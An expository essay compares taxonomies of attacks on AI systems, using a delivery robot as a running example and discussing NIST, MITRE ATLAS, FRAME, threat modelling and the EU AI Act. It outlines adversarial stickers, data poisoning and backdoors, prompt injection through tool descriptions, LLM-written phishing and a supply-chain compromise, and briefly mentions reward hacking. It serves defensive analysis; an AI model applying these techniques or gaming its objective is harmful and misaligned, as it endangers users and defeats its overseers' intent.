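Suppose the delivery company discovers the sticker flaw in its robot's signal reader. Retraining the model may take months, and until then the company has to decide whom to guard against. An attacker with stickers has to walk up to the signal, one who alters the picture on its way from the camera has to get into the robot's software, and one who gets a technician to load altered pictures has to lie convincingly.

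The best argument for sorting attacks by channel is that each channel requires something very different from the attacker. A physical attack requires physical presence, a digital attack requires digital access, and social engineering requires someone's trust. Knowing which of these an attacker needs helps a defender estimate how many targets the attacker can reach, what evidence the attack will leave, and which staff could stop it. The location of the vulnerability isn't enough to answer these questions, because an attacker can often reach the same weakness through more than one channel.

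### Presence, access and trust

Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a terrorist who disrupts self-driving cars with electrical tape and a good pair of shoes, and puts the cost of the tape at $1.50. The walking limits the attacker more than the tape does, because the pattern has to be designed only once but every signal has to be altered in person. If each signal takes five minutes to reach and alter, 500 signals take about 42 hours, and someone could notice the attacker at any of them.

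The evidence of such an attack is on the street. Comiter stresses that it involves no hacking of the target and sometimes no computer at all. The company's logs may therefore contain only a record that a robot read a signal and moved, which leaves the network security team little to look for. Signal inspectors are best placed to stop the attack, or an operator who notices that several robots have made errors at the same crossing.

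Attackers have different degrees of digital access. Comiter starts with the easiest case for the attacker, who has the model file. An attacker who has only the training data can build a copy of the model and practise on that. One who has neither can still query the model if it is available online. An attacker who can't see the model's answers can use trial and error, for example by uploading variants of a banned picture until one stays up. Thousands of queries show up in the service's records, but an attacker with a copy can practise in private and appear there only for the final attempt.

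Digital attacks also scale best. If 500 robots run the same software, one flaw may let an attacker take over all of them with little more effort than taking over one. Comiter describes a similar risk in "monocultures", where many companies rely on one supplier's model and a single successful attack works against every product that uses it.

*The Shadow of Fraud* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes four steps that social engineering usually follows: gathering information, building a relationship, exploiting it, and carrying out the attack. It notes that in-person deception reaches few victims, while email and social networks reach far more. The evidence can be misleading because the person deceived into acting for the attacker is often authorised to take that action. A log might show an engineer logging in at a normal hour. The messages that deceived the engineer are better evidence, if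 anyone keeps them and is willing to report them. Managers can make this channel harder to use by requiring a second approval, and IT staff can limit what any one account can do.

These tendencies have exceptions. One altered signal at a busy crossing affects every robot that passes, and a robot with no network connection may be out of reach of digital attacks until someone plugs a cable into it.

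### Comiter's two axes

Comiter's scheme is an early statement of the physical and digital parts of this grouping. It first separates poisoning from input attacks, which alter what a finished system receives, and then places the input attacks on two axes. "Format" is whether the attacker alters a physical thing or a digital asset such as an image file. "Perceivability" is whether people can notice the alteration. Comiter gives examples of all four combinations:

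| | Physical | Digital |
|---|---|---|
| People can perceive it | Tape on a stop sign | Glasses drawn onto a photograph of a celebrity |
| People can't perceive it | A 3D-printed turtle that a model classifies as a rifle | A photograph of a panda with a tiny change to every pixel |

An attack's format, physical or digital, affects how hard it is to make. A camera has to turn a physical object into pixels before the model receives it, and fine detail can get lost. For example, if an attack depends on making one point slightly brighter and the next slightly darker, a camera that blurs the two together cancels out the changes. Physical patterns therefore often have to be larger and coarser. Someone who alters the image file after capture doesn't have this problem, which is why Comiter considers digital attacks easier to craft and better suited to invisibility.

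Knowing whether people can perceive an attack helps with the separate decision of whether to send staff to look for it, and sorting by channel alone doesn't capture this. Staff who walk the robot's route could find tape on a signal, but they would miss a sound too high for human ears. Comiter says attackers can use such sounds against voice assistants because microphones still pick them up.

But perceivability is harder to apply than format. Comiter points out that people may see tape on a sign and think nothing of it, since they are used to graffiti and wear. The turtle's pattern is also visible, but it counts as imperceptible because it blends in with the shell's natural markings. Two people could reasonably classify the turtle differently, depending on whether they ask what an observer can see or would find suspicious.

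Comiter doesn't classify poisoning attacks on either axis, but sorts them by what the attacker corrupts: the dataset, the learning algorithm or the finished model. The algorithm is vulnerable in federated learning, where many users' devices each train a small model on their own data and the company combines the results. An attacker who controls some of the devices can send corrupted results. An attacker can also corrupt a finished model by breaking into the computer that stores it and replacing the file.

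The format axis would have been useful for poisoning too, as one of Comiter's own examples shows. A country collects the radar signatures of an adversary's aircraft to train a system that recognises them. The adversary can alter the aircraft so that the readings are misleading before they reach the database. Encryption and intrusion detection won't help, because nobody has broken in. This is a physical attack on a data-based vulnerability, and it calls for different precautions from a digital one.

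### What a social channel adds

Comiter's scheme has no social engineering channel because its subject is the manipulation of AI systems. Deceiving staff belongs to ordinary cybersecurity, for which Comiter mentions user education as a standard remedy. Comiter accepts that ordinary break-ins can supply the datasets or model files needed for an attack on AI, but the scheme doesn't cover how the intruders get in.

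The social engineering channel covers attacks in which a person with legitimate rights does something on the attacker's behalf. These attacks may involve no pattern on the signal and no bug in the software. A defender who classifies attacks only as physical or digital would probably label a stolen password "digital" and might then look for a fault in a login page that works as intended.

One objection is that social engineering is a different kind of category from the other two. Most of it now arrives by email, chat or phone, so it often overlaps with the digital category. Yu and colleagues distinguish an attack's medium, through which the attacker contacts the target, from its method. On that view, "physical" and "digital" are media and social engineering is a method, so a phishing email counts as both digital and social engineering.

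The channels do overlap, but a rule can settle most cases. A step is social engineering if it would have failed had the target known who was asking and why, whether the request came by email or in person. Malware that runs as soon as an email arrives, without anyone opening it, is digital. Tailgating, which means following an employee through a secure door, is social engineering if the employee holds the door because the stranger's badge looks convincing, and physical if the stranger slips in unnoticed.

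### People who build, supply and run AI systems

Staff with credentials are the obvious targets, like Jackie, the robot manager who opened the model-train brochure. The people who maintain shared code are less obvious, because they usually don't work for the companies that depend on them.

Axios, a free library that JavaScript programs use to make web requests, has more than 100 million downloads a week, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. In March 2026, attackers targeted a lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, with an approach that he said they had tailored "specifically to me". The article reports that experts attribute the attack on Axios to North Korean hackers.

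The Hacker News' *UNC1069 Social Engineering of Axios* (2026) quotes Saayman's account. The attackers posed as the founder of a well-known company, copying its branding and its founders' likenesses. They invited Saayman to a real Slack workspace, with plausible LinkedIn posts shared in its channels, and then scheduled a Microsoft Teams meeting. The call was fake, and on joining he saw a false error message about his system. According to the post-mortem that Solar Designer forwarded to a security mailing list in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), the campaign gave the attackers access to his computer. They then used his account on npm, the public index of JavaScript packages, to publish two malicious versions of Axios.

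OpenAI was one of many organisations affected. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI acted because the attack might have compromised a certificate that Apple computers use to confirm that an app comes from OpenAI. The danger was therefore to the apps people use to reach OpenAI's models. Because Axios is a general-purpose library, the case is better evidence of how attackers reach AI companies than of attacks aimed at AI.

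OpenAI could hardly have trained Saayman to distrust the meeting, but it could make the later, digital step less effective. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* describes controls that OpenAI introduced faster after Axios, including better protection for the credentials in its software-building systems and a minimum release age, which makes an installer ignore new package versions until they have been public for a set time. A minimum of one day would keep out a malicious version that the package index removes within hours, but it would also delay an urgent security fix by a day. The controls have limits, since OpenAI still had to replace a certificate after the later attack through TanStack, another source of shared code. It found no unauthorised changes to its published software.

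This is another reason to label each step of an attack separately. A company may have a lot of influence over the later steps even if it has none over the person the attackers deceive.

Data workers can change what a model learns without breaking into anything. An attacker might convince a labeller that the instructions have changed, or get hired as a labeller under a false name, which is close to the risk that Souly and colleagues raise about outside contractors. In the hiring case, the attacker deceives the recruiter and then enters the wrong labels personally. The company can check identities more carefully, or have two people label each picture independently, which roughly doubles the cost of labelling. If an attacker controls 5% of a large pool of labellers and the company assigns pictures at random, both labels will come from the attacker for only about one picture in 400.

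Users who approve an agent's actions are a newer target. Hu and colleagues recommend that a person confirm risky commands, but an attacker can try to deceive that person. Suppose the delivery robot's operator receives 200 requests a shift to let a robot leave its planned route, and nearly all are harmless. An attacker could phone beforehand, pretending to be from the council, and say that a certain crossing is closed. The operator may then approve a harmful request, and the attacker wouldn't need a password. The company could show the operator the robot's camera view next to each request, and reduce the number of requests so that each gets more attention. It is disputed whether the model that sends the requests can also be a victim of social engineering.

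### How well AI-written phishing works

The main limit on social engineering used to be labour. Attackers could send the same crude message to everyone, or research a few people and write to each of them convincingly, which is known as spear phishing. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a language model does the research and the writing.

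The experiment included 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany and was part of the university's regular anti-phishing training. Software searched the web for each person's email address and read up to five pages. One language model picked out the personal details and another turned them into a short profile. A third model chose a suitable false sender, such as a conference organiser, and a version of that model with extra training wrote the email. For comparison, a senior security researcher wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, with five minutes to research and two minutes to write each one. Everyone else received a generic email written by either a person or AI.

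| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks per delivered email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues divide by the number of AI-personalised emails sent, which gives a click rate of 10.0%, and conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate. The effect of personalisation is probably smaller, because only people with some public information online could receive a personalised email, while most of those who received a generic one had none. In small control groups of people who had public information but received generic emails, click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% and averaged about 5.9%. Compared with these groups, AI personalisation raised clicks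 by a factor of about 1.8.

More information about a person didn't help the attack either. People with short profiles clicked on 12.7% of the AI-personalised emails, those with medium-length profiles on 12.1%, and those with the longest profiles on 6.3%. Czybik and colleagues found that emails based on long profiles matched the person's actual details less closely. People with large public profiles may also be warier, although the data on generic emails don't clearly show this.

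The cost may matter more than the click rate. Each AI-personalised email took 45 seconds on a single graphics chip and cost about three cents, or roughly 30 cents per click. The human expert spent about 29 minutes per click. In a test, the university's commercial spam filter flagged one of 3,949 emails.

Other studies disagree about whether people still write better phishing emails than AI. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, a 2026 journal article, reports an experiment with 101 recruited participants in which 54% clicked on fully AI-generated emails, the same share as for emails by human experts, and 12% clicked on ordinary scam emails. SecurityWeek reports tests by Hoxhunt, which sells anti-phishing training, in which AI was 31% less effective than human experts in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. The human advantage in the university study rests on 24 clicks,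 so the true rate could plausibly be from 16% to 33%. Its AI emails also came from small models that can run on an attacker's own hardware, and Czybik and colleagues got better profiles in a small trial with ChatGPT. The staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the rates. It would be unwise to assume that people will keep writing better phishing emails than AI.

In all these experiments, AI was the attacker's tool and people were the targets. Nobody tried to make a model misbehave, so the emails alone fall outside a classification of attacks on AI systems. If a similar email stole a delivery robot operator's password, it would be a social engineering step in such an attack, whether AI or a person wrote it. The experiments still bear on the case for sorting attacks by channel because they change the estimate of how far social engineering scales. Defenders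 can no longer assume that attackers will send personalized messages only to senior staff.

### Channels in a risk score

Some risk assessment methods already treat physical and digital routes separately. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes one for people who know their own system well but aren't experts in attacks on machine learning. The system's owner picks a possible attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers 33 questions. Two of them cover how easily that attacker could compromise the training data and the labels, respectively. Two more cover how easily the attacker could manipulate the deployed system's inputs, one digitally and the other physically.

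For each type of attack, FRAME converts the relevant answers into numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies them to estimate how feasible the attack is. It does this once with the score for digital inputs and once with the score for physical inputs. After rescaling, it multiplies each result by the success rate of similar attacks in published research. This gives two likelihoods, which it combines:

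L = 1 − (1 − L<sub>digital</sub>) × (1 − L<sub>physical</sub>)

Finally, it multiplies L by a score for the harm the attack would do and ranks the attacks.

The separate likelihoods help in deciding what to fix. Suppose the sticker pattern has a likelihood of 0.5 through the physical channel and 0.2 through the digital one. The overall likelihood is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Perfectly securing the link between camera and model would lower it only to 0.5, while inspecting the signals often enough to cut the physical likelihood to 0.1 would lower it to 0.28. This calculation is correct only if the two routes are independent. If both depend on the same flaw in the model, it overstates the combined risk.

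Shapira and colleagues also found that digital attacks succeed more often than physical ones in every field they examined. These success rates come from experiments in which the attacker could already alter the input, so they don't show that a given company should worry more about digital attacks. For a robot on a public street, a sticker may be far easier to apply than a change to an image file. The data are also rough. A language model extracted them from research papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. Three experts rated FRAME's overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 across six real systems, but they had already seen its rankings, which may have made them more likely to agree.

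FRAME has no question about social engineering. An outsider who would find it very hard to change the training labels directly might phone a labeller and trick them into doing it, so an owner who considers only the direct route may underestimate the risk. In the robot example, adding a social route with a likelihood of 0.3 would raise the overall figure after signal inspections from 0.28 to about 0.5. An owner could partly make up for the missing question by running the assessment twice, once for an outsider and once for an employee whom an outsider might deceive.

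### Crossing the two groupings

FRAME's questions about training data concern where a weakness lies, while its questions about digital and physical inputs concern how an attacker reaches the system. Crossing the two groupings completely gives nine combinations. For the delivery robot they might look like this:

| Vulnerability | Physical | Digital | Social engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-based | Cross the road in a crowd on "wait" while robots film, so that software that labels signals by watching pedestrians records "walk" (hard to fill) | Buy an expired web address that still supplies pictures to the training set | Get a labelling job under a false name and mark "wait" signals as "walk" (could move) |
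| Model-based | Wear a jacket with a pattern that makes the robot overlook the wearer | Make invisible changes to the doorstep photograph that customers upload, so that the model approves an unsafe drop-off point | Persuade a tester to reveal the model's scores for certain pictures, then use them to design stickers (hard to fill, could move) |
| Environmental | Broadcast false GPS signals from a parked van (could move) | Publish a malicious version of a code library that the robot's software installs | Phone the operator, pretending to be from the council, and get a dangerous detour approved |

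Attacks in the same row need similar repairs, and attacks in the same column require similar things of the attacker. A defender would want both labels, as the environmental row shows. All three of its attacks exploit something outside the model, but a different person or team can stop each one: a navigation engineer, the team that builds the software, and the operator's manager.

The crowd at the crossing is hard to arrange. The attackers have to know how the company labels its footage and when its robots will pass, and they have to gather the crowd often enough to affect training. They might not need to do so very often, since about 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor in a language model, but that finding may not carry over to a signal reader.

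The false GPS broadcast counts as physical here because the attacker changes a signal in the physical world, though someone who thinks of GPS as a stream of data could call it digital. The false labeller attack could also be classified differently, because it has two steps. Deceiving the recruiter is social engineering and entering the wrong labels is digital, so putting the whole attack in a single category leaves out one of the steps.

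A social engineering attack that exploits a model vulnerability is the hardest combination to illustrate convincingly. The tester's mistake gives the attacker information, but the stickers fool the model, so the attack is classified as physical. The vulnerability is also hard to classify. Retraining the model might have stopped the attack, but so might a rule against sharing scores, which would be a change to the environment. If a model can be a victim of social engineering, an example is much easier to find, because an attacker could try to talk the robot's language model into unlocking the lid.

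## The case for sorting by attacker or by whole system

The attacker who tricked the tester wanted the model's scores. Neither grouping records what an attacker knows or wants, and some researchers think a classification should start with these. Others would start with the whole system, listing everything in it that needs protection and then asking how someone could get at each item, through the model or through ordinary software.

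### NIST's five dimensions

NIST's current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts by attacker and classifies attacks along five dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to the yellow-dot attack, which plants a backdoor through mislabelled pictures.

| Dimension | Options | The yellow-dot attack |
|---|---|---|
| System type | Predictive AI, which classifies or estimates things; generative AI, which produces text, images and other content | Predictive: the model sorts signals into "walk" and "wait" |
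| Life-cycle stage | Training or deployment | Training, though the attacker has to show the robot a dot later |
| Goal | Availability breakdown, integrity violation or privacy compromise; for generative AI, also misuse | Integrity violation: the robot crosses when it should wait |
| Capability and access | For example, control of the training data, the model, the source code or the inputs, or permission to send queries | Control of some training pictures and their labels, and of what the camera sees at the crossing |
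| Knowledge | White-box (full), black-box (little or none) or grey-box (in between) | Grey-box: the attacker knows which public collection the company uses but not how the model is built |

An availability breakdown stops other people from using the system, and an integrity violation makes it produce what the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information, which can include details of the model itself. Misuse means getting around the owner's limits on the system, such as a chatbot's refusal to help with a crime.

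The extra dimensions are useful when two attacks fall into the same simple category but need different defences. Suppose the robot's makers label all their pictures themselves. The attacker can no longer mark a "wait" signal as "walk", and has to upload pictures that mislead the model even with correct labels. Vassilev and colleagues call this clean-label poisoning and list it separately. Both attacks exploit a data-based vulnerability, so the company can't tell from that category alone that checking the labels will stop only the first.

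They also note that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the research literature that require the attacker to control both the training data and the later inputs. The company therefore has two chances to stop the yellow dot, in the picture collection and at the crossing, but the label "data-based" draws attention only to the collection.

Sorting by goal is more awkward, because one method can serve several goals. The same attacker could instead upload thousands of randomly labelled pictures until the model became too unreliable to use. This would still be data poisoning, but with the goal of an availability breakdown. NIST's index of attacks lists some methods more than once for this reason. Prompt injection, or giving a language model instructions that override its owner's, appears under all four goals for generative AI.

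The identifiers for these repeats are inconsistent in the index. Clean-label poisoning has the same identifier under two goals, while model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself, has three identifiers. Since June 2025, the publication record for Vassilev and colleagues has listed an error on the first page of the index, so some entries may change.

This kind of repetition doesn't make the goals themselves overlap, and a real attacker usually has one main goal, but defenders often can't tell what it is. A company that finds 300 mislabelled pictures doesn't know whether someone was planting a backdoor, sabotaging the model or labelling carelessly. It can still tell that the problem is in the data, which is all it needs to know to use the simple grouping.

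### What NIST leaves out

None of the five dimensions records the attack's channel (physical, digital or social engineering). Control of a deployed model's inputs covers both putting a sticker on a signal and changing the image file, so the category doesn't show whether the attacker has to be there in person. Control of the training data likewise covers both deceiving a labeller and breaking into the labelling software.

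The taxonomy also omits most of what this classification calls the environment. Vassilev and colleagues accept that AI systems are open to attacks on the platforms they run on, but leave those to "traditional cybersecurity taxonomies". They include supply-chain attacks only where these exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, as when a supplier provides a model with a backdoor. The taxonomy therefore excludes the Bluetooth takeover of the humanoid robot and the theft of passwords through LiteLLM. A company that used it would need a second taxonomy for such cases. The environment category covers them, though it may be too broad.

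NIST's scheme is considerably harder to use. For predictive AI it has two stages, three goals, six capabilities and three levels of knowledge, which makes 108 combinations. Generative AI has the same stages and levels of knowledge but four goals and four capabilities, which makes another 96. The two simple groupings have nine combinations between them. Many of NIST's 204 combinations must be empty, and some attacks need more than one capability, so the number is only a rough guide to the effort involved. A specialist planning tests may well want that much detail, but a manager deciding who should investigate a fault probably won't.

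NIST (2026) released a draft of a newer edition on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December, so the 2025 edition remains the latest final version. The draft focuses on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them. It also replaces the term "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, but keeps the older hierarchy of learning methods, life-cycle stages and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

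### ATLAS and the attacker's next aim

MITRE, the American non-profit that runs CVE and CWE, also sorts by attacker, but according to the attacker's aim at each stage of an attack. Its *ATLAS* (2020) groups techniques for attacking AI systems by these aims, which MITRE calls tactics, and labels each technique by how well evidenced it is. Release 2026.07 has 16 tactics, 14 of which link to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The other two are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack tailored to it.

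Someone who wants to send the delivery robot into traffic might use five of the tactics. The attacker reads the company's engineering blog to find out which model the robot uses (reconnaissance) and downloads a similar public model (resource development). The attacker then designs a sticker that fools the downloaded model (AI attack staging) and takes it to a street where the robot's camera will see it (AI model access). If the robot rolls into the road, the attacker has reached the last tactic, impact.

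The simple groupings would describe all this as a physical attack on a model-based vulnerability, which is correct but covers only the last part of the attack. ATLAS also includes the earlier steps, which shows where a defender might have noticed or hindered the attacker. For example, the company could have left the model's name out of its blog. It could have done little about the sticker's design, because the attacker did that work on a private computer, and MITRE accepts that offline preparation is hard to counter. The links to ATT&CK also help, because many security teams already know its terms.

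As with NIST's goals, some methods fit under more than one aim. MITRE mentions poisoning under attack staging, where it prepares for a later step, and under persistence, where poisoned data helps an attacker keep a foothold after the company changes its passwords. MITRE also warns that techniques for gaining higher permissions often overlap with those for persistence.

*A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy* (Pispa and Halunen, 2024) gives three reasons why ATLAS would not work well for sorting vulnerabilities. One vulnerability can enable several attacks, so it would need several entries. Some techniques concern how a company builds AI into a product or opens it to the public, which may be an intended use rather than a weakness. And the catalogue is so detailed that readers can't easily see which parts of a system are weak. Pispa and Halunen recognise that MITRE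 designed ATLAS for attacks rather than vulnerabilities.

ATLAS is an alternative to grouping attacks by channel, and the choice between those two is closer. Its tactic of gaining access to a model covers everything from full knowledge of the model's internals to a place on the street where the system collects its data. A defender can tell from the label "physical" or "digital" whether to send out an inspector or read the server logs, but with ATLAS has to look at the individual techniques. Channel labels don't put the steps of an attack in order, though, so ATLAS seems better for reconstructing a long intrusion such as the one at LiteLLM.

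### What could influence each asset

*Threat Modeling for AI*, by three Intel researchers, starts from the system. Threat modelling means working out in advance what an attacker could do to a system. The paper objects to doing this one attack at a time, as ATLAS encourages. A security team that works this way takes a known attack and checks whether each of its steps is possible against the company's product. When someone publishes a new attack, the team has to examine the product again. The team also needs to see into every part of the system, which few companies can do because they buy datasets and ready-made models from others.

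The researchers propose reversing the process. The team first lists the system's assets, the things an attacker might want to read, change or block. For each known flaw, it records what power the flaw gives an attacker over each asset. It can then look up which attacks those powers allow. When a new attack appears, the team compares it with the same records.

*Threat Modeling for AI* has eight types of asset:

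- inputs
- outputs
- details about outputs, such as confidence scores
- datasets
- the model's parameters
- the criteria for testing and monitoring the model
- the results of that testing and monitoring
- the settings that developers choose before training, called hyperparameters

An attacker can have nine kinds of power over an asset. Four are levels of read access, from seeing all of it to observing only how often the system uses it. Four are levels of write access, from changing anything in it to adding something without being able to see the rest. The ninth is the power to withhold the asset from others.

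The power to add data without seeing the rest, which the researchers call "contribute", matters a great deal in AI. An attacker can poison a training set by planting text on a web page, without being able to read the rest of the set. The same power is enough for some prompt injections. A language model often reads a tool's description along with the user's request, so an attacker who can rewrite the description can add instructions to the request without seeing it.

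An attacker who controls one asset gains weaker control over others. Suppose an ordinary bug in the link between the robot's camera and its computer lets an attacker change any frame. The frames are the model's inputs, so the attacker can influence its outputs, for example by turning a "wait" signal into an adversarial example. If the company also saves frames for retraining, the attacker can add to the training data and so influence the next model's parameters.

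The bug in the camera link shows how a conventional flaw becomes an entry point. It is in ordinary software, and the simple grouping labels it environmental. With that label, the bug goes to the right programmers, and their patch closes both routes at once. But the programmers can't tell from the label how urgent the patch is, and the training team can't tell that it should check the frames the company has saved since the bug appeared. The asset-centred analysis shows both, so it is clearly better in this example.

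It also deals more neatly with the tester who gave away the model's scores. Scores are details about outputs, and the attacker gained the ability to read them. A test report that lists the pictures the model gets wrong would also help an attacker, and it counts as an asset in its own right, whereas the simple grouping treats it as just another file in the environment.

The analysis also shows which permissions the company's own programs need. The training program has to read the dataset but doesn't need to change it. If the company gives it read-only access, an attacker who breaks into it can't alter the stored pictures, although they may still be able to tamper with the model.

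This analysis takes work, because eight assets and nine powers make 72 questions for every flaw, and the answers can differ between data collection, training and deployment. The Intel researchers reduce the work by assuming that an attacker with a strong power also has the weaker ones that go with it, and they have written a program that automates part of the analysis. Someone still has to describe the system accurately first, which is reasonable to ask of a large company with a security department. A firm with four engineers and a rented model may get further by asking whether a flaw lies in the data, the model or the environment, as long as it then asks what else the flaw could affect.

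### Whether AI vulnerabilities are a new kind

The asset-centred approach analyses software bugs and model weaknesses together, which makes sense only if the two have enough in common. In July 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a Stanford programme on cyber policy brought together experts from industry, universities, law and government to discuss the question. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, and write in a footnote that they don't see vulnerabilities in modern machine learning as "different in kind" from other vulnerabilities.

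They define a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to break a security policy, whether or not anyone has written the policy down. A misread signal and an open Bluetooth connection can both meet that definition. Yet the main text lists four ways in which AI vulnerabilities do differ from those in traditional software:

- They arise from a complicated interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, which makes them hard to predict and the possible inputs hard to test.
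- Repairing one may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at its normal work, or may not be possible.
- They can be short-lived or local. If a company keeps retraining its model, or adapts it separately on many devices, an attack on one version may fail on another, and so may a defence.
- People often disagree about what counts. Someone who wears sunglasses in front of a face recognition camera may be attacking it or enjoying the weather.

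The footnote and the list are compatible, because most of the differences concern how hard these vulnerabilities are to find and what defenders can do about them. Musser and colleagues expect companies to keep running some AI systems with known weaknesses and to limit the damage in other ways, because a complete fix may not be possible. They recommend that organisations try extending their existing security procedures to AI before creating separate ones.

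Both points support keeping the data, model and environment grouping. The grouping includes ordinary software flaws, as a system-wide view requires. It also separates flaws that a programmer can patch from those that may require retraining the model, which a single list would not do.

An earlier MITRE report, *Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021), compared attacks on machine learning with the list of possible consequences in CWE, the catalogue of software weaknesses. The weaknesses were varied and some were new, but the consequences were familiar: attackers read or change data they shouldn't, hide what they are doing, get past a protection or stop the service. For example, researchers found that adding strings of text to malware could get it past Cylance's AI-based detector without stopping the malware from working. An ordinary bug in a virus scanner could have had the same result.

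Grouping attacks by shared consequences helps a manager compare risks across a company. Like any scheme that sorts attacks by result, it is less useful for finding a repair.

### Microsoft's intended and unintended failures

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard, defines the subject even more broadly. It lists 11 failures that an attacker causes on purpose and six that happen without an attacker. The six include reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers didn't want, and testing that doesn't resemble the conditions the system will meet.

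Listing accidents beside attacks makes sense for the people who do the repairs. If the robot misreads a signal tilted by the wind, it will probably also misread one tilted by a thief, and the same extra training may help with both. But telling accidents from attacks depends on intention, which an investigator at the crossing may be unable to establish. The data, model and environment labels don't depend on intention, because a vulnerability is the same whoever or whatever triggers it.

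The 2019 list also recorded whether each attack breaks the usual rules of access to a computer system. Seven of the 11 do not. Someone who copies a model through its public service, for instance, sends queries just as a paying customer would. The other four, such as tampering with a model while a customer downloads it, involve a breach of access or trust. This distinction is useful because it shows that passwords and permissions can't be the whole defence, which neither simple grouping shows directly.

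Microsoft tried an early version of the list on its own teams and 23 outside partners, and found that developers and lawyers tended to think of AI failures as familiar software attacks such as data theft. It then put the list to use, requiring its engineers to do threat modelling on machine-learning systems before release and giving its incident responders a standard way to classify AI vulnerabilities. Microsoft adopted the list even though it was fairly plain and had overlapping entries. For example, adversarial examples appear once in general and again for the physical world.

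### Phase, damaged quality and control

Pispa and Halunen wanted to classify vulnerabilities across the whole system in less detail than ATLAS does. Their scheme has three steps. In the first, an analyst decides which phase of the system's life the vulnerability affects: development, training or deployment. Development includes the software libraries, hardware and ready-made models that go into the system, and deployment includes later maintenance.

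Next, the analyst picks which of seven qualities the vulnerability damages: accuracy, fairness, privacy, reliability, resiliency (recovering from an attack), robustness (still working acceptably during one) and safety. Pispa and Halunen leave out security, transparency, explainability and accountability because they think any vulnerability damages all four, so including them wouldn't help distinguish one vulnerability from another.

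The last step rates how far the system departs from its intended behaviour and how much control the attacker has. The scale has seven levels, given here with examples for the delivery robot:

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Works correctly | The range sensor stops the robot whenever stickers fool the signal reader |
| 1 | Works, but less well | The robot takes several seconds longer to read each signal |
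| 2 | Does nothing | The robot stays at the kerb |
| 3 | Takes unintended actions within its normal limits, undirected by the attacker | The robot crosses at unpredictable moments |
| 4 | Takes unintended actions within its normal limits, directed by the attacker | The robot crosses when the attacker shows it a yellow dot |
| 5 | Takes unintended actions beyond its normal limits, undirected | The robot corrupts the company's database of orders |
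| 6 | Takes unintended actions beyond its normal limits, directed | The robot runs the attacker's software with its safety systems off |

This scale is the scheme's most original part. It separates the yellow dot, which gives an attacker control, from random mislabelling, which only makes the robot erratic, even though both attacks are data-based. The scale doesn't measure severity, however. Pispa and Halunen point out that disabling a car's collision avoidance, which is low on the scale, can be far worse than taking full control of its entertainment system.

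The deployment phase is less informative than the data, model and environment labels because it covers both adversarial examples and faults in how the running system handles its users. The robot's sticker flaw and a bug in its login page would both fall under deployment, even though the first needs retraining and the second needs a patch. But the phases make it easier to see when a company should look for a problem. Pispa and Halunen also think the distinction between physical and digital suits attacks better than vulnerabilities, and the two groupings apply it to attacks.

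They try the scheme on two published attacks, one of which puts stickers on traffic signs. They assign this attack to deployment and judge that it damages accuracy and safety. If a car mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, they choose the undirected level, because the car won't necessarily speed up. If it mistakes a speed limit sign for a stop sign, they choose the directed level, because the car will most likely brake. The same weakness in the same model therefore gets two ratings, depending on which sign the attacker picks and what the rest of the car does.

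The other attack hides a malicious circuit in a chip that runs the model. Pispa and Halunen put its effect at "level 1 or 2", which is ambiguous because they number the scale inconsistently. They write that it starts at zero, and the traffic sign example follows that numbering, but their list of levels runs from 1 to 7. The rating means that the system works less well or stops if the scale starts at zero, but that it works correctly or less well if the scale starts at one. The numbering is easy to correct, but it shows how a seven-step scale can cause disagreement even before anyone examines a real system.

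### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, includes a list of attacks that carries legal weight. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants, to withstand attempts by outsiders to exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which manipulates ready-made components used in training
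- adversarial examples, or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The Act originally applied this duty to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules.

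The list is a rough classification. The first items describe what the attacker manipulates, later ones describe what the attacker wants, and the last is a weakness rather than an attack. Most of the list fits under data and model. It omits stolen passwords, malicious software packages and deceived staff, though the general duty to withstand outsiders may cover them. A company that treated the five items as a complete checklist could miss much of the environment. The data, model and environment labels would at least prompt it to look there, and the physical, digital and social engineering labels would prompt it to consider its staff.

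### What extra detail costs in agreement

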